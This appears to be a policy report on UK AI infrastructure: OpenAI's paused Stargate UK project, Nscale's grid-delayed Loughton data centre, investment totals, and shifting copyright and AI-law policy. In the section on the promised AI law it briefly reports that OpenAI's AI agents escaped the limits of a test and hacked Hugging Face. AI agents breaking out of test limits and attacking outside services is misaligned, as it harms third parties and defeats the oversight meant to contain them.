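| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data centres, including one with DataVita in Scotland |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Its British business, up to 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | More than £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
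| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | £39 million | Its London headquarters, over two years |
| OpenAI, for Stargate UK | No figure | Not applicable |

The seven sums add up to about £31.4 billion. The total therefore seems to include no money from Stargate UK, so the project's pause did not reduce it. Press coverage often linked the project to the total because the government had announced them together and had named OpenAI as one of five contributing companies.

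The £31 billion total also includes money from AI Pathfinder, which is a British company, and spending on offices and researchers that Microsoft, Google and Salesforce would have done to some extent anyway. Officials wrote that the investments "have been injected into the UK today", although Salesforce's will take until 2030. DSIT also seems to have counted CoreWeave's £1.5 billion again in January 2026, as part of the £8.2 billion for the Lanarkshire growth zone. Each total may be accurate on its own, but adding the growth zones' £28.2 billion to the £31 billion would count CoreWeave's money twice.

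The list does not include Blackstone's £10 billion. Ministers and the regional authority called the money "committed", but James Seppala, Blackstone's European chairman, called it "projected investment".

### The pause and the replies

OpenAI confirmed the pause on 9 April 2026. The first chips had been due in the first quarter of the year. Capacity's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation* (2026) credits Bloomberg with breaking the news that morning, but Knobloch says Politico had reported it the day before.

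In its statement, OpenAI said it was still exploring Stargate UK and would go ahead once "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible. It did not give a target price for electricity, name a law or set a date to review the decision. It promised to keep hiring in London, home to its largest research centre outside the United States, and to continue its work on AI in public services.

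Ben Spencer, the Conservative science spokesman, blamed the government, saying Labour had chased headlines with big technology firms while neglecting British start-ups and "the fundamentals that actually attract investment at home". A DSIT spokesperson replied that the department was creating the right conditions for investment and was still working with OpenAI. The National and Computer Weekly quoted no response from Nscale, which had lost a prospective customer.

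Ministers gave fuller answers to written questions in Parliament over the next three weeks. On 21 April, Narayan told MPs that energy pricing and regulation had not changed since the government announced the zone. He said Cobalt Park was talking to "a number of alternative offtake customers", without naming them, and that the growth zones did not depend on any one investor (Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026)). A week later he told another MP that investment decisions were "a matter for private companies" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), a separate question with the same title).

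Baroness Lloyd of Effra went further on 29 April, telling the Lords that OpenAI was carrying out "a wider recalibration of its global Stargate programme" and that the pause did not reflect conditions specific to Britain (Parallel Parliament, *Capital Investment*, 2026). OpenAI had just named two such conditions. As evidence, she pointed out that OpenAI was doubling its London staff. That is good evidence that OpenAI values British researchers, but it is weak evidence about the conditions for building data centres, because an office uses very little electricity.

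Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have since announced a restart or a cancellation, so as of December 2026 the project is still paused, with no published timetable.

Nscale has a smaller British project under way with Nvidia and the telecoms company BT, to provide up to 14 MW of sovereign capacity at three existing BT sites. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) calls this a fraction of what Stargate UK promised. That is true of the 31,000-chip version, but at 2 kW a chip, 14 MW would run about 7,000 GPUs, close to the whole first phase.

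### Electricity prices

Industrial electricity costs much more in Britain than in the United States, though estimates of the gap differ. Cavanaugh and Singer put British prices at three times American ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) puts them at more than four times, and in July the same outlet gave a similar ratio for Finland, Norway and Sweden. These comparisons are broad, since large users often negotiate their own contracts and prices vary widely between American states.

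The following is a rough estimate of how much the difference would have cost OpenAI for the first phase. It assumes that 8,000 GPUs draw 2 kW each, including cooling, and run at full power all year.

- The chips would draw 16 MW and use about 140,000 MWh a year.
- Every £100 per MWh of difference in price would therefore add about £14 million a year.
- If an American operator paid £60 per MWh, a price chosen only for illustration, a British operator would pay £180 at three times the price or £240 at four times.
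- The gap would then be £120 to £180 per MWh, or about £17 million to £25 million a year.

The chips and buildings would cost far more. GamesBeat's *Nvidia partners with Nscale on 300,000 GPU AI infrastructure project* reports that Nvidia and its partners planned to invest up to £11 billion in British data centres with 120,000 GPUs. That is about £92,000 per GPU, or £730 million for 8,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, estimates that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's project in the United Arab Emirates, will cost $7.6 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, 16 MW would cost about £450 million.

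If the equipment lasts five years, the extra electricity over that period would cost £84 million to £126 million, or between 11% and 28% of the cost of the chips and buildings. The percentage would be about the same for 31,000 chips, because both costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

This sum is large enough to affect a decision. GPUs cost roughly the same everywhere, so electricity is one of the few big expenses a company can reduce by choosing another country. OpenAI can handle ordinary ChatGPT traffic almost anywhere, so paying an extra 11% to 28% for it would make little sense.

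But OpenAI had said Stargate UK was for work that needed to stay in Britain. A hospital or defence customer with that requirement cannot use a cheaper data centre in Texas, so Stargate UK should be compared with other British sites, all of which face high prices. Such customers might accept a higher bill. If there were too few of them to keep 8,000 chips busy, OpenAI would have had to use the rest for ordinary traffic, and then the price difference would matter a great deal. OpenAI named NatWest and Oxford University as existing users of its technology, but announced no customer for the sovereign capacity.

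The timing also suggests that energy prices do not fully explain the pause. British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025. Narayan made the same point in his answer to MPs, although his claim that nothing had changed was true only of government policy. Market prices had risen by April because of the war with Iran, and Britain was particularly exposed because it relies heavily on gas-fired power stations.

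Government policy had, if anything, moved in OpenAI's favour. DSIT had proposed its electricity discount for growth zones in November, and on 20 April the energy minister Michael Shanks promised a consultation on it (Parallel Parliament, *Electricity*, 2026). At the North East rate of £14 per MWh, the discount would save the first phase up to £2 million a year, about a tenth of the estimated gap. If price was OpenAI's main objection, the discount was far too small to resolve it.

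### Which regulation?

OpenAI's statement contains the single word "regulation". The company does not seem to have said publicly which rule it meant.

Most reporters assumed OpenAI meant copyright. The government had considered letting AI developers train models on copyrighted work without permission, but backed away from the idea in March 2026, a few weeks before the pause, without settling on an alternative. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that OpenAI was particularly concerned about copyright, but quotes nobody from the company saying so.

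Copyright is an odd reason for pausing Stargate UK, because the dispute is about training new models. OpenAI had described the project as a place to run models it had already trained, which it could do under the existing rules. Copyright could still matter indirectly if OpenAI hoped to train models in Britain later or wanted to show its displeasure. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the argument "laughable" because the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems and plenty of regulation. He thought energy costs and overstretched investment plans were more likely causes.

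Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, took the complaint more seriously. He told Computer Weekly that the government had left everyone in limbo by "ducking" the copyright question, and he called for a general AI law to make the rules clear. Uncertainty can deter a company from signing a long contract. But such a law might also have introduced new duties for OpenAI, so it is hard to know whether the company would have welcomed one.

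Planning and grid rules would be a more natural concern for a data centre project, but OpenAI paused Stargate UK before anyone had applied for planning permission to expand Cobalt Park, so planners had not delayed or refused anything. A 16 MW first phase would also have been much easier to connect to the grid than the 500 MW projects that dominate the queue.

Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, suggested that OpenAI might be using the pause to press ministers for clearer support. A vague condition suits that purpose because ministers cannot prove they have met it, and OpenAI can decide when they have. There is no direct evidence that this was the company's aim, but OpenAI could settle the question by naming the rule it wants changed.

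### OpenAI's finances and its projects abroad

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reported that the pause also came as OpenAI reined in ambitious spending plans before an expected initial public offering. Capacity reported that OpenAI had pushed back several other large developments the same week. A company preparing to list has good reason to avoid long rental contracts, because new investors will see them as debt. McCluggage called the pause "prudent positioning" and also mentioned the shortage of advanced chips and doubts about how soon AI would make money.

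OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a 230 MW data centre that Nscale would design and build, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. As in Britain, OpenAI was only a possible customer, writing that it "welcomes the opportunity" to rent capacity there. The Norwegian site had the cheap electricity that Britain lacked, and it was more than three times the size of the largest version of Stargate UK.

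OpenAI did not go through with that plan either. On 15 April, six days after the British pause, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held talks with Nscale without reaching an agreement. Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips at the site instead. Baroness Lloyd's "recalibration" fits both cases much better than high electricity prices and British copyright law, which cannot explain why OpenAI failed to sign in Norway.

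Her explanation is still incomplete, because OpenAI was not cutting back everywhere. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published on 29 April, the day she answered the Lords, reported that its American programme was ahead of its commitment to secure 10 GW by 2029. Epoch AI expected the first part of the project in the United Arab Emirates to be running by December 2026. OpenAI seems to have concentrated on a few very large projects and dropped its smaller plans to rent from Nscale in Europe. Britain's prices would have made Stargate UK easy to drop, even if they did not prompt the cuts.

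After OpenAI stepped back, Nscale had a replacement customer in Norway within a week, and Microsoft had already committed $6.2 billion there. In Portugal, according to The Next Web, Nscale invested €695 million to supply a Microsoft data centre with 66,000 GPUs, more than twice the maximum for Stargate UK. Cobalt Park was still in discussions. Energy prices may therefore matter more to its future than they did to OpenAI's original decision, because any other company considering renting there will also compare it with Norway and Portugal.

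### The site visit and the headline figures

On 3 July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project. The Next Web's summary of the investigation does not identify the site, though Cobalt Park was the only one OpenAI had named. The summary repeats OpenAI's April statement to give the company's side.

The finding is more awkward for ministers than for OpenAI. OpenAI had promised only to explore the plan, and a company that rents computing power can leave the operator to check the building, cooling and electricity supply. Failing to send anyone to look would have been strange if OpenAI had signed a contract for 8,000 chips, but there is no sign that it did. Ministers, however, had used the same plan as evidence that thousands of chips were on their way to the North East.

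The Guardian had already investigated the government's investment claims in March 2026, when its reporter Aisha Down visited the site of a planned Nscale supercomputer and found a working scaffolding yard. The site, in Loughton, Essex, belongs to a separate project with Microsoft, though some later accounts mistakenly link it to Stargate UK. The investigation also found that the government had announced a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed.

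The Guardian called such pledges "phantom investments". It found that the £14 billion of private commitments the government cited in January 2025 was based on companies' own reports. DSIT admitted it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

Narayan defended the government to MPs in April by saying that private companies decide how to spend their own money. He also pointed out that most of the large projects had press releases on the government's website. Ministers cannot force OpenAI to rent chips, and they would have little to announce if they waited for every building to open. But the problem began with a press release. Ministers could keep announcing pledges and publish alongside them a list of each company's signed contracts, planning applications and spending to date. Stargate UK would have had no entries in any column, so people could have seen the lack of progress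 without visiting North Tyneside.

Ministers have continued to announce large sums. At London Tech Week in June 2026, two months after the pause, they promoted new pledges from the chip designer AMD and the cloud company Nebius.

Microsoft pledged £22 billion, about 70% of the £31 billion, so it matters much more to that total than OpenAI does. Part of its pledge was for the supercomputer at Loughton. *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026) reported that Microsoft pulled out of that project in October 2026 over concerns about its power supply. This left Nscale without its only publicly announced customer there.

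## The delayed Nscale data centre at Loughton

Six months after OpenAI stepped back from Stargate UK, Nscale lost Microsoft as the customer for its other main British project. Microsoft had agreed to rent computing power at a data centre in Loughton, an Essex town just north-east of London. The companies had promoted the site as the future home of the UK's largest AI supercomputer. OpenAI had complained about electricity prices, but Nscale's problem at Loughton was that it could not get a large enough grid connection.

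### What Nscale planned

In early 2025 Nscale promised to invest $2.5 billion, about £2 billion, in British data centres over three years. The company said it had bought a site in Loughton that was "equipped to support 50MW" and could expand to 90MW, according to Digitalisation World's *AI hyperscaler, Nscale, to invest $2.5 billion*. Capacity Media's *Nscale to invest £2bn in UK data centres for AI computing expansion* reported that the site was due to open in the last quarter of 2026 with room for up to 45,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nscale also forecast 250 permanent jobs, at least two and a half times Birtwistle's estimate for a full-scale data centre.

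Nscale presented a revised plan in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. It would now install 23,040 GPUs by the first quarter of 2027, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). That is about half the original number, but probably only the first stage. The expansion to 90 MW would make room for roughly 41,000 GPUs, at about 2.2 kW each.

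It is less clear what the £2 billion was for. Nscale originally meant it to pay for several British data centres, but *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) gives it as the estimated cost of Loughton alone. The site could easily cost that much. At £92,000 per GPU, the average for Nvidia's British investment plans, 23,040 GPUs and the buildings to house them would cost £2.1 billion, which would use up the whole budget.

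Microsoft was the anchor tenant. Its agreement covered Loughton and sites in Texas, Portugal and Norway, and was reportedly worth $24 billion in total. Nscale would build and own the Loughton data centre, so it carried most of the risk if the project ran late.

### The scaffolding yard

The Guardian's Aisha Down found a working scaffolding yard at the Loughton site in March 2026, at most nine months before the data centre was originally due to open. Planning documents support the finding that the yard was the Nscale site. Workplace Journal's *UK’s largest AI data centre planned for Essex, creating 750 jobs* puts Nscale's four-acre plot on Langston Road. Loughton Town Council's *Planning and Licensing Committee Minutes* (2026) for 16 March list three applications for a data centre at "Alandale Scaffolding, Langston Road". The minutes do not mention Nscale, but the location and type of project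 match.

The scaffolding company, Alandale, had wanted a data centre there before Nscale became involved. *Plans For a Three-story Data Facility in Loughton, Northeast London* (Oladimeji, 2023) reported that Alandale had applied to build one with its own electrical substation.

Land records still listed another company as the site's owner after Nscale said it had bought the land, according to The Next Web (2026). Nscale's statement may still have been true, since a buyer can agree a purchase months before completing or registering it. A working yard on the site is also consistent with a real project, because a landowner can use the land until the builders arrive. But construction could hardly have been close, since Epping Forest District Council was still considering the building's size, appearance and drainage in mid-March.

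The new design was 50% taller and 55% larger by volume than the one the district council had already approved in outline. The town council objected. It wanted independent evidence that the data centre would not strain the local grid or raise residents' costs, and assurances about water and noise. But the town council can only advise, and the district council approved the new design.

Residents continued to oppose the project. Loughton Town Council's *Planning and Licensing Committee Minutes* (2026) for 20 July, the day Burnham took office, mention a petition with more than 2,000 signatures and the support of the local MP, Neil Hudson. Councillors told the 34 members of the public at the meeting that the project already had outline permission. The council had settled the main planning question, but details such as archaeology and security still needed approval. Nscale told the Telegraph that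 month that it remained fully committed to the project.

### Why the power may not arrive until the 2030s

Pratty reported on 13 July that the Loughton data centre was still waiting for a 90 MW grid connection, which would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. By late September, the wait was expected to last into the 2030s. Running at full power all year, a 90 MW data centre would use as much electricity as about 315,000 typical homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

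Nscale had said in early 2025 that the site was "equipped" for 50 MW. It may have meant the building's design or a connection it expected to receive. It cannot have meant a working 50 MW supply, because that would have been enough for the entire first stage, and Microsoft's chips would not have been delayed.

Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, attributes the 2030s date to "authorities", and Wheatley attributes it to "grid officials" who could not provide adequate power any sooner. Neither names the network company or the equipment it would have to build. Nscale has called the delay a "London-wide grid issue", which suggests that the lines and substations serving the wider area are short of capacity and that a new cable to Langston Road would not be enough.

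Alandale's application had listed power among the site's advantages. The supply may have been good enough for the data centre Alandale planned, though Oladimeji's report does not give that centre's electricity needs. A site with plenty of power for ordinary servers can still have far too little for tens of thousands of GPUs.

### The alternatives

Nscale looked for ways to open without the full connection. According to Pratty, it was in talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company that makes solid oxide fuel cells. These produce electricity through a chemical reaction instead of by burning fuel, and operators can install them beside a data centre. They usually run on natural gas, so they need a gas supply and still emit carbon dioxide. Running 50 MW this way all year could emit up to about 175,000 tonnes, using the same method as the earlier estimate for gas-powered data centres. Nscale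 had originally promised data centres "powered by clean energy".

The Data Centre Covenant would let a strategic data centre generate its own power until its grid connection is ready, but the Treasury published it ten days after news of Microsoft's withdrawal. Ministers do not appear to have said whether Loughton counts as strategic.

An even smaller first phase is another possibility. Nscale originally planned to start at 50 MW and grow to 90 MW, but the grid could not supply even 50 MW. With 10 MW, Nscale could run about 4,600 of the 23,040 GPUs. Dina reports that Nscale has opened its main Norwegian site in stages, with 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW data centre now running. Nscale does not seem to have proposed anything similar for Loughton, and a start that small might not have kept Microsoft, which had agreed to rent a far larger installation.

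Nscale said in October that it was still exploring other power sources for Loughton, along with other places in Britain where it could expand. Moving some of the chips might be the quickest solution, though the 14 MW planned at BT's sites could run less than a third of all the chips.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

The Telegraph reported on 18 October that Microsoft had pulled out. Microsoft confirmed it the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). The company told Patrizio that the decision "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale (*Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, 2026).

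Microsoft did not give a reason in its published statement. The power delay is the most likely reason, because Nscale mentioned the grid when it responded to the news, and a customer expecting chips in early 2027 would have had to wait at least three years. By then, newer chips would probably have made the planned ones much less attractive.

Microsoft still wanted Nscale's computing power, but in places where it could get it sooner. In April it rented the capacity in Norway that OpenAI had not taken, and it has signed a letter of intent with Nscale for a campus in West Virginia. These decisions do not fit the other possible explanation for the withdrawal, a general retreat by Microsoft. The withdrawal does not necessarily reduce Microsoft's £22 billion British pledge, since the company could spend the money on other sites.

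Delays like this are common. Sightline Climate, a research company that Pratty cites, found that 26% of data centre capacity ran late in 2025. It estimated that 30% to 50% of the capacity expected worldwide in 2026 could be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages or local opposition.

### What it meant for Nscale's finances

The timing was bad for Nscale, which had filed confidentially in September for an initial public offering and applied to list on the New York Stock Exchange. It hoped to raise up to $3 billion, possibly before the end of October.

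Losing Loughton removes only a small part of Nscale's expected income. Patrizio reports that Nscale's contracts were worth more than $103 billion. The Microsoft deal, which covered Loughton and three other sites, was worth less than a quarter of that. Nscale said that its other contracts were unaffected and that its relationship with Microsoft "remains strong and long-term".

Investors had more reason to worry about whether Nscale could build on time. Customers have agreed to pay the $103 billion in the future, and Nscale generally has to deliver working computers to earn it. Its Norwegian site was six months behind schedule, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Dina. Wheatley adds that the site had cooling leaks, regulatory problems and a fire. Some contracts also require a data centre company to compensate customers for late delivery. Neither company seems to have said whether the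 Loughton contract required this.

Nscale also depends on two customers, Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic, for about 85% of its contracts by value. Anthropic alone agreed in August to spend $45 billion over six years. If either customer cut back, a few British contracts could not replace the income. Losing one site is manageable, but it reminds investors that a customer this large can withdraw from a late project.

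Nscale had raised more than $5 billion by July from backers including Nvidia, Nokia and Dell. That is a lot for a young company but little compared with the cost of the data centres it has promised to build, so it needs to keep raising money from investors and lenders. The market for such companies was already weak. Shares in CoreWeave, a larger competitor, fell 25% in the week before the Loughton news, and the Australian company Firmus abandoned its own listing because it could not attract enough support.

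### The price of electricity and access to it

Nscale's Loughton project had a committed customer and, by July, planning permission for the larger building, but not enough power. The company's other main British project, Cobalt Park, had no committed customer, though it may have had room for the first phase of Stargate UK.

Cheaper electricity could have helped the first project but not the second. If the government had cut the price at Loughton by £100 per MWh, several times the largest growth zone discount, a 50 MW data centre running at full power would have saved about £44 million a year, but only once it had a connection.

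High electricity prices and poor grid access also need different remedies. Ministers can lower prices through subsidies, exemptions from network charges or changes to the electricity market, and a discount can begin as soon as the rules allow. Improving access means building lines and substations, or giving one project capacity that another would have used. New equipment can take years to plan and build, even once funding is agreed.

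On-site generation lets developers partly overcome limited grid access by spending more. If Nscale installed fuel cells, it would have to buy the equipment and its fuel, and might pay more for each unit of electricity than it would on the grid, but it would have power several years sooner. That could be worth the money for a company renting out expensive chips that age quickly, which helps to explain why some developers are turning to gas despite high British energy prices.

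### Would growth zone status have helped?

Loughton is not in any of the five AI Growth Zones, and it would have struggled to meet their 500 MW threshold. Even the expanded data centre would have needed less than 100 MW, and Nscale could not count on getting that much power by the 2030 deadline.

If ministers had made an exception, Loughton could have received engineering help and priority for capacity freed by cancelled projects, which might have moved it up the grid connection queue. Priority could have saved years if speculative projects were holding capacity they would never use, but if the local network was physically full, as Nscale's description suggests, Loughton would still have had to wait for new equipment. The government was also still consulting in March 2026 on powers to give strategic projects priority, which left little time for those powers to help Loughton open in early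 2027. Loughton would not have received cheaper electricity either, because the discount does not cover Essex.

The covenant now offers help to strategic data centres outside the zones, so Nscale may have another chance. But Ofgem's proposed rules would require large projects to show they have a credible customer. They would also require Nscale to guarantee between £21 million and £64 million for a new 90 MW connection. Loughton had a credible customer until October. To attract another, Nscale will probably need a believable date for getting power, but under the proposed rules it could need a customer to keep its place in the queue.

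## Policy reversals on copyright, AI law, digital ID and supercomputing

The electricity grid caused the delay at Loughton. Critics of British technology policy also blame ministers, who they say change course too often for companies to plan ahead. Most of their evidence comes from four policies.

| Policy | Starting point | Changes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and AI training | December 2024: ministers prefer an exception with an opt-out | March 2026: ministers drop that preference | Law unchanged, reviews under way |
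| Law on the most powerful AI models | June 2024: Labour promises binding rules | Ministers postpone the bill several times | No AI bill, but new powers proposed in a cyber security bill |
| Digital ID | September 2025: compulsory for proving the right to work | January 2026: voluntary; July 2026: scrapped | Some login and digital wallet services remain |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | October 2023: Conservative ministers choose the site | August 2024: cancelled; June 2025: revived | £750 million promised |

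### What AI training copies

Copyright gives writers, artists and other creators control over who copies their work. Training an AI model starts with a lot of copying. Developers usually use web crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, and store the results. Engineers clean this material and split it into small units. The model processes the units many times while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The finished model contains statistical patterns drawn from the works, but generally not the works themselves.

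British law lets researchers copy works for non-commercial data analysis if they have access to them. This exception doesn't cover companies training commercial models, which need a licence unless they own the material or its copyright has expired.

Starmer's government consulted on changing this between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the four options:

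- **Option 0:** leave the law as it is.
- **Option 1:** strengthen copyright so that developers need a licence in every case.
- **Option 2:** create a broad exception for data mining, which means copying works in bulk so that software can analyse them.
- **Option 3:** create the same exception, but let rights holders opt out and make developers disclose more about what they use.

Ministers preferred option 3, under which a company with lawful access to a novel could have copied it for training without asking or paying, unless the author had objected in advance. At present the company has to ask for permission.

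### Copyright since 2024

AI companies argued that an exception would support innovation in Britain and that competing countries already had more flexible rules. In the EU and Japan, developers can train on publicly available works without negotiating licences, under certain conditions. Developers argue that US law allows this too, a question now before the courts. The government accepted that such rules encourage companies to train their models in those countries. But some AI companies and researchers also disliked option 3, because the opt-out would have made Britain's rules stricter than its competitors'.

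Rights holders objected that companies would train AI on their work without paying and then sell products that compete with it. They also thought the opt-out was impractical. For example, a photographer can mark pictures on a personal website as off limits, but cannot easily mark the copies that newspapers, clients and fans have posted elsewhere.

Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports that the consultation drew 11,520 responses and that only 3% of respondents backed the opt-out. This figure is a poor guide to public opinion, since most responses reflected the views of the creative industries and many followed template letters. But it does show that the proposal, which was designed as a compromise, had failed to win over either side.

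Peers in Parliament then tried to add protections for creators to a bill about data. The two Houses sent the bill back and forth until the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, as the law firm Slaughter and May explained in *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026).

Ministers met the deadline and dropped option 3 as their preference. Kendall said that the government "no longer has a preferred option", and promised no reform until ministers were confident it would work for both creators and the economy. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called the report "a pause and reset". Another firm, Osborne Clarke, noted that all the options remained open. The report's clearest proposal for changing the law, on a smaller matter, was to end the special protection that Britain has given since 1988 to works a computer creates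 without a human author.

The government reversed a stated preference in response to a consultation. The law never changed, so no company lost a right it had relied on. Ministers deserve little blame for consulting people and listening to them. They are more open to criticism for taking so long, because almost two years after the consultation opened, creators and developers still don't know what the long-term rules will be.

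Some of the follow-up work has also slipped, including a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice) that ministers had promised for summer 2026. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, asking when it would begin. In the letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked which minister and department are responsible for AI and copyright. She wanted answers by 30 October, but Murray does not appear to have published any.

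Responsibility for intellectual property has been unclear since the July reshuffle. Narayan spoke for the government on the subject as recently as May, but the announcement of his new job did not mention it. World IP Review reported that the omission prompted calls for stronger representation at the heart of government. The official fact sheet on the reorganisation does not mention intellectual property either.

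Copyright policy seems to sit in the business department, DBIST, where Narayan is also a minister, although the culture department represents many of the people most affected. The best clue is that DBIST answered Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The petition gathered more than 10,000 signatures, enough to require a government response, and DBIST replied on 27 August that it was considering the idea as part of a wider review.

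There is no good evidence that any of these policy reversals changed an investment decision. OpenAI blamed "regulation" when it paused Stargate UK but did not say which rules it meant. The government admitted in its report that it had "limited and uncertain evidence" about copyright's effect on AI, and that it did not know whether reform would attract significant investment. Copyright mainly affects the training of models. McKinsey forecast that most of Britain's computing power will be used to run finished models, and if so, copyright should have less influence on where companies build data centres.

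A court case has also made it less clear how much British copyright law can achieve. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, for copying its photographs. Breese (2026) reports in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then rejected a separate claim because the model did not store Getty's works. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

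If the High Court's reasoning stands, a developer can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain with little risk under British copyright law. Strict rules could then push training overseas without getting British creators paid. This weakens the case for option 1 but does not make option 3 much more attractive, since a company that can already train freely in another country may see little reason to move training to Britain.

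### The promised AI law

In its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim that July but did not include a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary agreements on safety testing legally binding. By June 2025 ministers had delayed the bill until at least 2026 and were discussing a broader one that would also cover copyright. Starmer left office without introducing it.

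Britain therefore still has no law specifically for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that laws for sectors such as medical devices and financial services may apply to some uses of AI. Ministers also have broad emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

Burnham's government came under pressure to act almost immediately. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah raised the incident in a letter to Narayan on 4 September, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal duties.

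More than 70 MPs and peers urged Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical form of AI that could escape human control. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

Later that month, at Labour's annual conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the data centres and energy to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

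This was a weak argument. Buyers said Narayan was "overstating the position" because developers can train legally on material they own or license. A company that uses other people's work without permission risks being sued but is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright is also a poor safety rule, because it controls whose work goes into a model rather than what the model can do. It might barely restrict Ineffable Intelligence, one of the Sovereign AI Fund's own investments, whose AI is meant to learn without human data.

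The argument also conflicts with the government's growth policy. Narayan relied on a shortage of data centres that ministers are trying to end, and on copyright restrictions that they had wanted to loosen until March. He put current capacity at about 1.4 GW, although DSIT had estimated 1.6 GW for autumn 2024. If the growth zones succeed, the data centre shortage will become a weaker barrier every year.

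His other statements left more room for a new law. In a letter to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his speech at Imperial College on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He said the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already going through Parliament, to protect essential services from new threats.

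A week later ministers proposed an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. More detailed regulations would follow consultation with industry.

Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, ministers could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. They could inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and penalise it if it refused. Smith objects that ministers introduced such broad powers at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine them.

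The amendment comes closer to Labour's 2024 promise than anything before it. It is narrower in that it applies through the essential services that use AI and focuses on cyber security. It could still reach the handful of companies the manifesto referred to, because so many organisations use their models. The bill had not become law by the end of November, and the regulations will determine how much it requires of developers.

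After a long delay, the government has changed its approach to AI law, apparently prompted by recent events. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. He also asked companies to cooperate with the AI Security Institute and promised to pass the cyber bill. The Prime Minister's Office did not announce a separate AI bill.

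Some evidence suggests that companies hold products back from Britain, but none of it concerns the lack of an AI law. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. The figure for the EU, which has a general AI law, was 11%. Britain has no such law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7%. The EU's higher figure suggests that a stricter law might delay more releases, though Britain and the EU differ in many other ways, and a delayed release is not the same as lost investment.

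Burnham also told MPs that some people in the AI industry had asked governments to intervene because they feared progress was outpacing safeguards. They might prefer a clear law to another year of waiting.

### Digital ID and the money it was meant to save

Starmer announced the digital ID scheme in September 2025. Anyone starting a new job would have needed the ID, held on a phone, to prove their right to work in Britain. After strong public opposition, ministers removed that requirement in January 2026. Employers would still have to carry out digital checks, but workers could use other documents, such as a passport with a chip. The government continued to develop a voluntary ID for public services.

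The government first retreated from compulsory digital ID to a voluntary version under public pressure. Burnham then clearly reversed the policy by scrapping the voluntary version when he became prime minister in July. He himself was fairly consistent, because he had publicly opposed compulsory ID checks when Starmer proposed them, as Ball points out.

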